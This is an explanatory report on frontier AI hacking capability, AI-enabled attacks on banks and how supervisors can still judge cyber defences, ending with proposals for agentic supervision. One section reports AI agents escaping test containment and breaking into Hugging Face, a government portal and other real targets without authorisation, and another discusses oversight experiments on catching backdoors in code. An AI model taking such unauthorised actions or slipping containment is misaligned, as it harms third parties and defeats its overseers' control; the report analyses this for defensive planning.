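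Later comparisons are mostly between a model's measured time and an estimate of how long a person would take. AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, a task that AISI says could take an expert about 12 hours. That would make the model roughly 70 times faster, but only on this one task, and an estimate can't show how much experts differ from one another.

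AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over a year, the tasks would become almost three times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

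In a joint statement on 15 May, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and did so faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. This fits Anthropic's assessment and the results on AISI's ranges. Irregular's elite challenges make it less certain that models also surpass the very best specialists, but this gives banks limited reassurance because few of their own security staff are at that level.

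### How quickly the skill becomes available

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical, its most dangerous category, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level, and delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI meanwhile gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refuses fewer security requests.

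Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale in November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. This is a sensible planning assumption, but it doesn't account for the safeguards in the public version. To get the performance AISI measured, an attacker would have to get around those safeguards without OpenAI noticing.

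Safeguards offer much less protection once comparable open-weight models exist, because anyone can download these and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw access. In July AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned against using this result to predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh nevertheless expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, and advises organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

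### The attacks on South Korean banks

Criminals have stolen data from banks without needing the strongest models. From late September to early October 2026, an attacker used AI to break into several South Korean financial firms. The US security company CrowdStrike found records of the intrusions on servers the attacker had used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) identifies the main tool as Artex, an open-source AI agent for security testing. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports that Artex's developer meant it for learning, code research and local checks, and warned against using it on online systems. Artex ran mostly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, and asked Claude for help finding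 groups that trade in Korean personal data.

At least nine banks have disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media, according to The Business Times. Shinhan Bank said the attack compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers. Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119 customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people. On 6 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers of the affected firms to watch for fraudulent messages and loan scams.

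CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and it has not confirmed how many firms the campaign reached. The evidence that the attacker used AI is stronger because it includes the tool's files and session histories, but it doesn't show how many of the break-ins would have failed without AI. CrowdStrike concludes that such tools let one attacker carry out several intrusions in a short time.

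In an earlier case, in September 2025, AI acted with more autonomy but less success. Attackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The model did 80–90% of the work, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, but only a few attempts succeeded. China's embassy rejected the attribution.

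### Agents that attacked without an attacker

The Standard reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. Australia later disclosed that an autonomous OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June. AISI also had an incident in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

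These incidents differ from the Korean attacks because no criminal chose the target. They matter to a bank that runs its own agents, since an agent with a legitimate task might break into a system that blocks its task. A list of permissions is weak protection if the agent can find a flaw in the software that enforces the list, even for a system in the OCC's lowest risk tier.

The tests that went wrong show that specialists in containing such systems can fail, and a bank usually has fewer such specialists than OpenAI or AISI. The tests are not good evidence of how often an ordinary bank agent would escape containment, because evaluators ask models to attack things, sometimes with safeguards off, whereas a bank asks its agent to do tasks such as matching invoices.

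### From spring meetings to deadlines

Financial authorities around the world first responded by asking banks whether their older computer systems could withstand models like Mythos. They had contacted banks by late April, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). However, in a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey completed before the Mythos announcement, only 24% of financial authorities collected data on firms' adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to begin within two years.

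The UK's joint statement in May created no new requirements, as Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) points out, but explained how existing rules on governance and resilience apply to frontier AI. The authorities also encouraged firms to consider automated defences that can work as fast as an AI attack, according to RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (2026). This advice is in tension with closer human review, since a defence that waits for an employee's approval may act too late.

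After a meeting on 1 June, the FSB warned that installing security updates, or patching, is important but can cause problems if firms rush it or do it badly, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). A bank normally tests an update before applying it to its payment system, because a faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can.

The ECB set the firmest terms. In July, it gave banks until the end of October to produce plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks, including better back-up and recovery.

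Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter published on 31 August that cyber risk was the most immediate concern that frontier AI raises for the financial system. According to the FSB's release on the letter, he asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. He also said that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

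Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's warning that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". The Zero Energy costs help explain the change in economics. If an attacker pays $168 per attempt and only one attempt in 50 succeeds against a real company, the average successful break-in costs $8,400 in computing and needs little skilled labour. Even a 2% success rate, which would look poor in a laboratory, could be profitable for a criminal who can make hundreds of attempts.

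By October, British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, in which a separate set of systems takes over if an attacker compromises the main ones. These systems are expensive, and the UK authorities preferred to work with banks rather than impose a requirement. Supervisors were also asking euro-area banks to map their own and their suppliers' use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One Reuters source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

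The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in its *Global Financial Stability Report* on 13 October that a major cyberattack could plausibly trigger financial trouble in the near term, as could a fall in AI-related shares or a jump in government bond yields. According to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, the fund found that in over 70% of cases so far in 2026, software suppliers had almost no time to repair a vulnerability before someone exploited it, up 20 percentage points in a year. AI may account for part of the increase, but the figure does not show how much.

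MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that, according to the IMF, a cyberattack would not necessarily threaten financial stability by itself but could if other weaknesses amplified it. For example, if an attack stopped a payment company used by 30 banks, worried customers at all of them might withdraw money even if nothing was stolen. The IMF wanted more investment in cybersecurity and stricter oversight of technology suppliers.

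### How banks use the same models for defence

Banks can use frontier models to search their systems for vulnerabilities before an attacker does. JPMorganChase could do this from April as one of Anthropic's partners. Supervisors in the UK and US have since asked banks to use frontier AI to find vulnerabilities and speed up repairs. One Reuters source thought lenders were doing a good job so far. In the UK government, models have found flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover, according to an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

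A bank has some advantages over an attacker in this search. It can give the model its private source code and a full plan of its network, and it can examine new software before customers use it. Its staff can also search openly for as long as they like, while an intruder risks discovery at every step.

However, safeguards can block defenders, because a request to find a flaw in a payment system looks much the same whether it comes from the bank's security staff or from a thief. Axios reports that frontier models have refused requests from many defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI address this with special access programmes that check who the user is. Supervisors already order authorised attacks on banks' live systems, and the testers who carry them out may need the same access.

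Fixing flaws is harder for banks than finding them. If a model found 2,000 flaws in a bank's systems in a month, and the bank's engineers could fix and test 40 a week, they would need 50 weeks to finish, even if the model found no more. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and Haigh advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. The bank also has to wait for its suppliers to fix the software it buys from them.

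The bank could therefore fix the most dangerous flaws first and have AI write and test many of the repairs. An engineer would still approve each change, because a bad one could block payments or introduce a new flaw. If she received 200 repairs a day, she would be as short of time as the employee who approves 600 payments. That employee can at least check the amount against an invoice, whereas the engineer may be approving a repair to a flaw she could not have found herself.

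## What can human reviewers still judge when AI outperforms the experts?

An engineer can check some of what an AI model reports about a flaw even if she could not have found the flaw herself. Bank supervisors have long worked this way. Few examiners could break into a bank's network, so they judge its defences from the bank's own answers, its maintenance records and authorised attacks by specialists. Each method relies on somebody's skill, and frontier models have made some of that skill a less reliable guide to what an attacker can do.

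### How supervisors judge a bank's cyber defences

Questionnaires are the cheapest method. A bank scores its own controls, and a supervisor or hired specialist asks for evidence. This relies on the bank's staff knowing where its controls are weak. The UK authorities use a self-assessment to judge a bank's threat intelligence, meaning its knowledge of who might attack it and how. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports that firms' scores beat their targets in every area that year, and that testers used 469 tactics successfully in 13 simulated attacks. These results are compatible because the scores measured threat intelligence, not defences. A supervisor who saw only the scores would have learned little about whether an attacker could get in.

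Examiners can also review patching without hacking skills, by comparing when suppliers issued security updates with when the bank installed them. The method relies on someone finding the flaw and issuing an update before an attacker uses it. A bank that ran OpenBSD and installed every update promptly could have passed such reviews for years while its systems still contained the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found.

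The most demanding method is a threat-led penetration test, an authorised attack on a bank's live systems that imitates real attackers. The UK version, CBEST, dates from 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. It has four phases, and the Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives their typical lengths.

| Phase | Typical length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
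| Initiation | 6 weeks | The regulator chooses important services to test, such as payments. A small control group at the bank identifies the systems behind them and hires two accredited companies. |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | One company studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, then writes attack scenarios. The regulator comments on them at a workshop. |
| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | The other company carries out the scenarios and assesses how well the bank detects and responds to them. |
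| Closure | 4 weeks | The bank completes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the repairs. |

The whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average. Only the control group knows about the test, so the bank's security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. The group can halt the attack at any time if it might damage a system or disrupt a service.

The EU's framework, TIBER-EU, works in much the same way. Spain's *TIBER-ES Implementation Guide* divides a test into preparation, testing and closure. A "red team" attacks, a "blue team" defends without knowing it is a test, and a "white team" inside the bank manages the exercise. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms selected by their authorities to undergo threat-led tests, generally at least every three years.

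All these tests assume that skilled people can imitate the attackers a bank is likely to face. Companies that carry out CBEST tests must employ certified testers, and Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming* says the lead testers need 14,000 hours of experience, or almost nine years at 1,600 hours a year. The Bank of England's guide calls for scenarios based on what is "probable rather than theoretically possible". It also acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and fewer legal and ethical constraints, so the bank being tested gives the testers some information to compensate.

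The regulator relies on the testers' skill too. Before the bank shares its reports, it removes technical details such as system names and configurations, because a thief could use them. Supervisors can question the conclusions, but the reports they receive don't contain enough detail to repeat the attack.

### What a clean result means

Testers usually find weaknesses. In 2025, 469 of their tactics succeeded, an average of 36 per test. Many of the underlying weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some help desks barely checked who was calling. These findings remain valid however good AI becomes, because a stronger attacker could use the same weaknesses.

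A clean result has lost more of its value. TIBER-EU has no formal pass or fail, but a bank's board may still take comfort from a test in which the attackers failed. Suppose a network contains three routes to the payment system, and a human team has a 20% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the team will miss all three 51% of the time (0.8³). An AI attacker with a 70% chance of finding each route will find at least one 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). About half of such banks would therefore get a clean result from the human team, even though the AI attacker would get into almost all of them.

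Testers could use frontier models themselves. A tester as good as the AI attacker in this example would miss all three routes less than 3% of the time, so a clean result would mean much more, but it would go out of date quickly. A CBEST of average length that began in January 2026 would have started before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and finished after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls these tests "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with automated testing of their own. That criticism applied before 2026, but test results now stay current for fewer months.

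### Doing a task and checking it

Confirming a flaw in a bank's software often takes little skill, even when finding it takes rare skill. A model that reports a flaw can supply the exact input that triggers it, and the bank's engineer can run that input on an isolated copy of the system. If the copy crashes or reveals another customer's balance, the flaw is real, even if she does not understand how the model found it.

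Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic used this kind of check to test its models on 21 known bugs. A model scored only if its input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions of a program. Ordinary software could compare the results, so nobody had to follow the model's reasoning.

A report that no flaws remain gives reviewers nothing to reproduce. One example is enough to show that some input breaks a program, but the claim that no input breaks it covers every possible input. For a program that reads files of up to 64 megabytes, the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, which is how automated tools could run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the flaw.

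Supervisors and banks have to make five different judgements about flaws, and AI's superior skill affects each to a different degree.

| Judgement | What helps settle it | What a less skilled reviewer can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Is this flaw real? | Reproducing it in a safe copy | Nearly everything, if the copy matches the live system |
| Which flaw should the bank fix first? | Knowing how the bank uses the system | A good deal, sometimes more than the model |
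| Is this fix safe? | Repeating the attack and replaying past work | That the known attack fails and normal work continues |
| Is the system now secure? | A proof, within its assumptions | Very little by inspection |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A decision by accountable people | Whether the bank can recover as it says |

#### Whether a flaw is real

Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them. The firms confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The sample was probably not random, so the rest may contain more false alarms. But the reviewers rejected 174 reports from a model that was better than most of them at finding flaws.

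By late May nobody outside Anthropic had checked the other 21,119 because there were too few reviewers. A bank could reduce such a shortage by having software attempt each reproduction.

The copy has to include the live system's defences. In one Anthropic benchmark, Mythos Preview turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials. The researchers had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such attacks. An engineer who reproduced one of these attacks without the sandbox would correctly conclude that the flaw was real but could easily overestimate the danger.

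#### Which flaw to fix first

People who know how an organisation uses its software still have an advantage in judging how severe a flaw is. Of 27 published flaws with official identifiers, Mythos Preview rated eight as critical. Only one kept that rating after outside scoring and review by the software's maintainers. The model misjudged the severity of 14 of the 27, overstating it in 13. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates tasks, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

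The model had read the source code, which does not show who holds such credentials at a particular company. A bank could give it that information, and newer models may be better at using it. Until a bank has tested whether this helps, engineers who follow a queue sorted by the model's ratings could make the wrong repairs first. Banks could learn from Anthropic's public ledger of its discoveries, which lists Claude's severity ratings alongside those of outside firms.

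#### Whether a fix is safe

An engineer can repeat the attack on the repaired copy to check whether the attack still works. She can also replay last month's payments through the old and new versions and investigate every difference. Suppose a repair makes the system reject malformed names, and the replay shows that it also rejects customers with accented names. She can see that this is wrong without knowing anything about the attack.

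Neither check rules out a new flaw in the repaired code. A repair can also remove the symptom without fixing the cause. Anthropic's researchers describe an earlier Claude model that found a real bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, but proposed an incorrect fix. The researchers traced the error to an unstable calculation and repaired the calculation.

Fixing the flaws that AI finds takes time. One month into Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to Mythos Preview, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Some developers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

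#### Whether the system is now secure

Even a very capable model cannot establish this by reading the code. In Anthropic's test with the 21 known bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when it had only the source code and three attempts at each. The later Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these successes may come from memory, because recent models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled. A clean report from such a model would be better evidence than one from a human reader, but four misses out of nine are too many for a bank to treat the report as an assurance.

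Mythos 5 did far better when the researchers told it which rule the program was supposed to obey. It then found 20 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code, and all 21 by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. The researchers had chosen the rule that each bug broke, a large hint that a bank could not give for unknown flaws. Still, bank staff would not need to be better hackers than the model to write down many important rules, such as that every debit needs a matching credit, and ask it to look for violations of each.

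A bank can also expose less of its software to attack. After Anthropic reported that outsiders could reach unnecessary code in OpenSSH, a program for remote access, the OpenSSH developers released a version in which about 20% of the code was no longer reachable before login. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic argues that such changes reduce the risk from all the unknown flaws in that code at once. An engineer can confirm that a feature is off more easily than that it has no flaws.

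#### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Even when AI is better at hacking than the experts, accountable people should decide how long customers should have to go without payments and who should bear the loss. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) explains that the UK's most important firms should consider how much payment disruption the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee will tolerate. The committee is responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, so it may accept less disruption than a single bank would.

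These decisions still depend on estimates that people may be unable to check. If a board accepts a 1% annual chance of a serious breach and the true figure is 20%, it has used its authority to accept far more risk than it intended. Recovery is easier to verify. A bank that says it can restore payments within four hours can switch off a test system in front of its examiners and time the recovery. An actual attack may do damage that the exercise did not include, but the exercise gives examiners more evidence than a written plan would.

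### What machine-checked proof adds

A mathematical proof can show that software has a given property for every input, without anyone testing each one. Until recently, such proofs took experts years for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

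The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test became a formal statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and the kernel of the proof system Rocq, a small program, checked each step. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 entry points in the libraries and took a few weeks. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

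OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody will read them, but a reviewer can trust the result without trusting Claude because the kernel should reject any mistaken step. Mathematicians accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November on the same basis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean, the system used for that proof, has kernels written in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

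This brings "Is the system secure?" closer to the judgements that a less skilled person can confirm, but how close depends on what the proof covers. The Anthropic proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. They don't cover hardware faults or programs that load other code while running. Banks' servers more often use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, so the x86 gap may narrow soon.

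A program that sends every payment to the wrong account and then exits normally still satisfies the no-crash statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

*Who watches the watchers* gives the example of a compression program verified in Lean. One of the program's main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers only files that the program compressed itself, not damaged files supplied by an attacker. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) adds that proofs often leave out the other software a program depends on and the way other programs call it.

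A bank's reviewers would therefore have to read the statement instead of the proof. Suppose the bank wants to prove that no payment above $1 million leaves without approval from two people. If the formal version only requires approval from two different accounts, one employee with two accounts could approve the payment alone, and the proof would still be valid. A payments manager could spot the mistake from a plain-language explanation of the statement, but she would need a specialist to check that the explanation was accurate. The formal statements in Anthropic's FlashProve, a tool for proving which model produced a reply, need a similar check. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), someone still has to compare them by hand with the design and the running code.

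### Experiments with weaker judges

Many claims about security are too broad to prove and cannot be reproduced. Researchers have tested whether arguments from strong models can help a weaker judge assess such claims. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

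The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts to rely on. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics and other subjects in which the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate helped less reliably there, with mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

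Critique gives the judge a list of possible faults instead of two opposing cases. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They helped largely by rejecting false alarms, as outside firms did with Mythos Preview's reports.

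*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models oversee stronger models as the gap in ability widens, measured on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9%, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10% in a game of finding a backdoor hidden in code. The second game is closer to a bank's problem, because a criminal or a misbehaving agent has reason to hide what it has done.

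These experiments used older models and artificial tasks, so the percentages will not apply to a bank. The experiments still suggest how an examiner might use a debate about a bank's defences. If the model arguing that the system is insecure produces a working attack, she can reproduce it. Otherwise, she has to judge between the arguments of two models with more expertise than she has, and the more persuasive argument may be wrong.

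### Is manual oversight becoming ineffective?

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) says that the rapid spread of AI agents is making manual oversight "increasingly ineffective". More specifically, it argues that AI now writes code so quickly and in such volume that people can no longer review it properly by traditional means. Software engineering is the financial industry's most mature use of AI, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment and another 33% developing it.

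In a survey of 628 firms, suppliers and authorities completed in January 2026, 51% named loss of human oversight as a risk, making it one of the most frequently named. The survey shows that people in the industry are worried, but it did not measure how many errors reviewers caught.

The claim holds for reading code line by line to decide whether a system is secure. The volume of code makes this harder, but reviewers missed the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg for decades before AI wrote much code. Manual review was weaker than banks and supervisors believed, and better attackers have made that weakness more damaging. The claim also holds in part for repairs, where an engineer can test the fix against the known attack but may miss a new flaw.

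The case for giving up human review is much less convincing for the other judgements. The firms that checked Mythos Preview's reports were short of people, but they could still tell real flaws from false ones, and maintainers corrected the model's severity ratings because they had information the model lacked. Faster code also does not remove a board's responsibility for deciding how much disruption its customers should bear. A bank that gave up all human review because of the Cambridge finding would lose the parts of it that still work.

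## Should supervisors run AI agents of their own?

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also applies its argument about manual oversight to bank supervisors. It thinks AI systems have become so fast, numerous and autonomous that purely human-led supervision is becoming less effective, and that regulators must adopt AI agents themselves. These agents would monitor, test and simulate risks, and respond to them at machine speed. The Mills Review, commissioned by Britain's FCA, recommended something similar in July 2026, three months after the centre's report. But it left key decisions to people, and the two proposals differ most over whether people or agents should respond to risks.

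### The case for agentic supervision

An examiner who visits a bank once a year learns about much of what its systems did only months later. The centre expects rapid, system-wide disruptions to become more likely if regulators keep to this schedule while banks hand more work to agents. The idea builds on *From innovation delta to regulatory singularity*, in which the centre's executive director, Zhang (2025), described a widening gap between financial innovators and their regulators.

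The centre's short call for agentic supervision gives no examples of the four tasks, which are monitoring, testing, simulating and responding. An agent could monitor banks by reading customers' complaints as they arrive. It could test a lender by sending it invented loan applications that differ in one detail, or simulate a crisis by modelling what happens when many banks' trading agents sell at once. Its response could range from an email asking for an explanation to an order to stop lending. Few people would mind an agent sending the email within seconds, but a mistaken order to stop lending could ruin a sound bank.

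The call does not specify who would approve such an order. In the same report, World Bank staff describe a consensus among authorities in emerging and developing economies that AI should support supervisors' judgement without replacing it. Supervisors would keep final authority over decisions made with AI and would need to be able to explain them. But if a person has to approve each response, only the work before approval can happen at machine speed.

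### How far authorities lag behind firms

The centre surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. They included 203 fintechs (newer, technology-based financial firms), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI suppliers, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. The organisations volunteered to take part and rated their own progress. The centre acknowledges that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply, so real adoption is probably lower than the results suggest.

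Forty percent of the financial firms reported an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 20% of the authorities. This gap overstates how far the authorities lag behind the banks they examine, because more than half of the firms are fintechs. Among traditional institutions, the figure was 30%. Among authorities, it was 33% in advanced economies and only 10% in emerging and developing economies. The comparison is rough because the 30% covers traditional institutions in both rich and poor countries, but the lag seems to be mainly a problem for authorities with less money and fewer specialists.

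A more serious weakness is that the authorities knew little about the firms. Only 24% tracked AI adoption at all, 18% collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and 5% collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. An agent cannot find patterns in data that nobody collects, so for many authorities a basic survey of the banks they supervise would be more useful at first.

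The survey answers predate Mythos Preview, and US examiners have since started asking banks to map their AI, so the 24% figure is probably out of date. The survey gives authorities a reason to improve their skills and data, but it did not test whether agentic supervision works, so it cannot show that agents would find more problems than extra examiners hired for the same money.

### What the Mills Review recommends

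In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Sheldon Mills (2026), an FCA executive director, makes agentic supervision the sixth of seven recommendations to the FCA's board. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* notes that the review does not claim to address wholesale markets, where financial institutions mostly trade with one another.

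Mills expects agents to make the FCA more efficient, help it catch more harm earlier, and let it keep pace with firms, consumers and criminals who use AI. He also argues that supervisors who examine firms one at a time can miss a problem the firms share, such as the effects of a change to a model that many lenders use.

He describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the person's role, and gives examples of what supervisory agents could do at the first four.

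| Level | The person's role | What the FCA's agents could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Search, summarise, draft and check information |
| 2: Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the AI | The same tasks, with supervisors fully in control |
| 3: Consultant | Guides an AI system that leads the work | Track risk indicators, link evidence across firms and propose further questions |
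| 4: Approver | Authorises actions that the AI has prepared | Prepare information requests, findings and other supervisory actions |
| 5: Observer | Monitors an AI system that acts within set limits | Outside the recommendation |

The fourth level is essentially human-in-the-loop oversight, and the fifth resembles human-on-the-loop. Mills wants the FCA to develop AI to the third and fourth levels but not the fifth. People would still exercise judgement, oversee the FCA's use of AI, and decide on intervention and enforcement. They would also deal with firms, except where an FCA agent communicates with a firm's agent.

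An FCA AI agent might request figures from a bank's agent and receive them without anyone on either side reading the exchange. This would be a sensible way to collect a late monthly return. It would be much less suitable if the FCA later wanted to use the answer as evidence against the bank, because the bank could reasonably object that none of its staff had checked it.

The FCA would start with tools that speed up its current work and prepare for agents that handle more of each case. It would also build tools to monitor the whole market, reorganise its teams to act faster on what the tools find, and train its staff. Mills wants the FCA to phase in these changes but sets no dates. The only deadline in his recommendations is for a separate review of general-purpose AI tools outside the FCA's remit, which he wants within three to six months, or by early January 2027.

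In the FCA's release on the review, FCA chair Ashley Alder said Mills's recommendations built on existing work, including the authority's own use of AI, but he did not commit the FCA to the agentic model. John Allan of the Investment Association, a trade body for investment managers, welcomed the FCA's "commitment" to develop AI-enabled supervisory tools, according to Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Allan's description goes further than Alder's response, although it is consistent with the FCA's stated ambition to become an "agentic regulator".

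The FCA also has a practical reason to automate. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, it is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. If each employee works 220 days a year, the FCA would need about 430 people to spend one day a year on each of these 95,500 businesses.

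### Tools that sort information and agents that act

Most AI that authorities use today appears to help staff find things. In the Cambridge survey, supervision and enforcement were the most advanced areas, but few authorities had moved beyond trials.

| Use by authorities | Fully deployed | In pilot or development |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance and detecting misconduct | 9% | 22% |
| Supervising controls against money laundering | 10% | 17% |
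| Financial conduct and consumer protection | 7% | 18% |
| Supervision and inspection processes | 5% | 19% |
| Monitoring risks to the whole financial system | 4% | 16% |
| Checking whether licence applicants are fit and proper | 6% | 9% |

These figures cover AI of all kinds, so they don't show how many authorities use agents. Monitoring system-wide risk, which is central to both proposals, is one of the less developed uses of AI. Only four of 107 authorities had fully deployed AI for it.

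*The future of agentic AI*, by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, treats actions that affect the outside world as the defining feature of an agentic system. A tool that ranks 1,000 complaints by urgency is not an agent in this sense, however sophisticated its model is. It becomes part of an agent if it can also choose which firms to question and send them the questions.

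An agent can also gather information without imposing anything on a firm. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority already uses agentic AI to detect drip pricing, in which a seller advertises a low price and adds unavoidable fees later, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. Finding such fees requires going through the purchase step by step, which is tedious for an inspector. If the agent misreads a fee, staff can repeat the purchase before they accuse the seller.

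Working faster does not help a supervisor who cannot understand what a bank's model is doing. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress*, published on the OECD's AI site, lists the opacity of some advanced models as a challenge to human oversight. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation owned by central banks, is developing Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA to address this problem.

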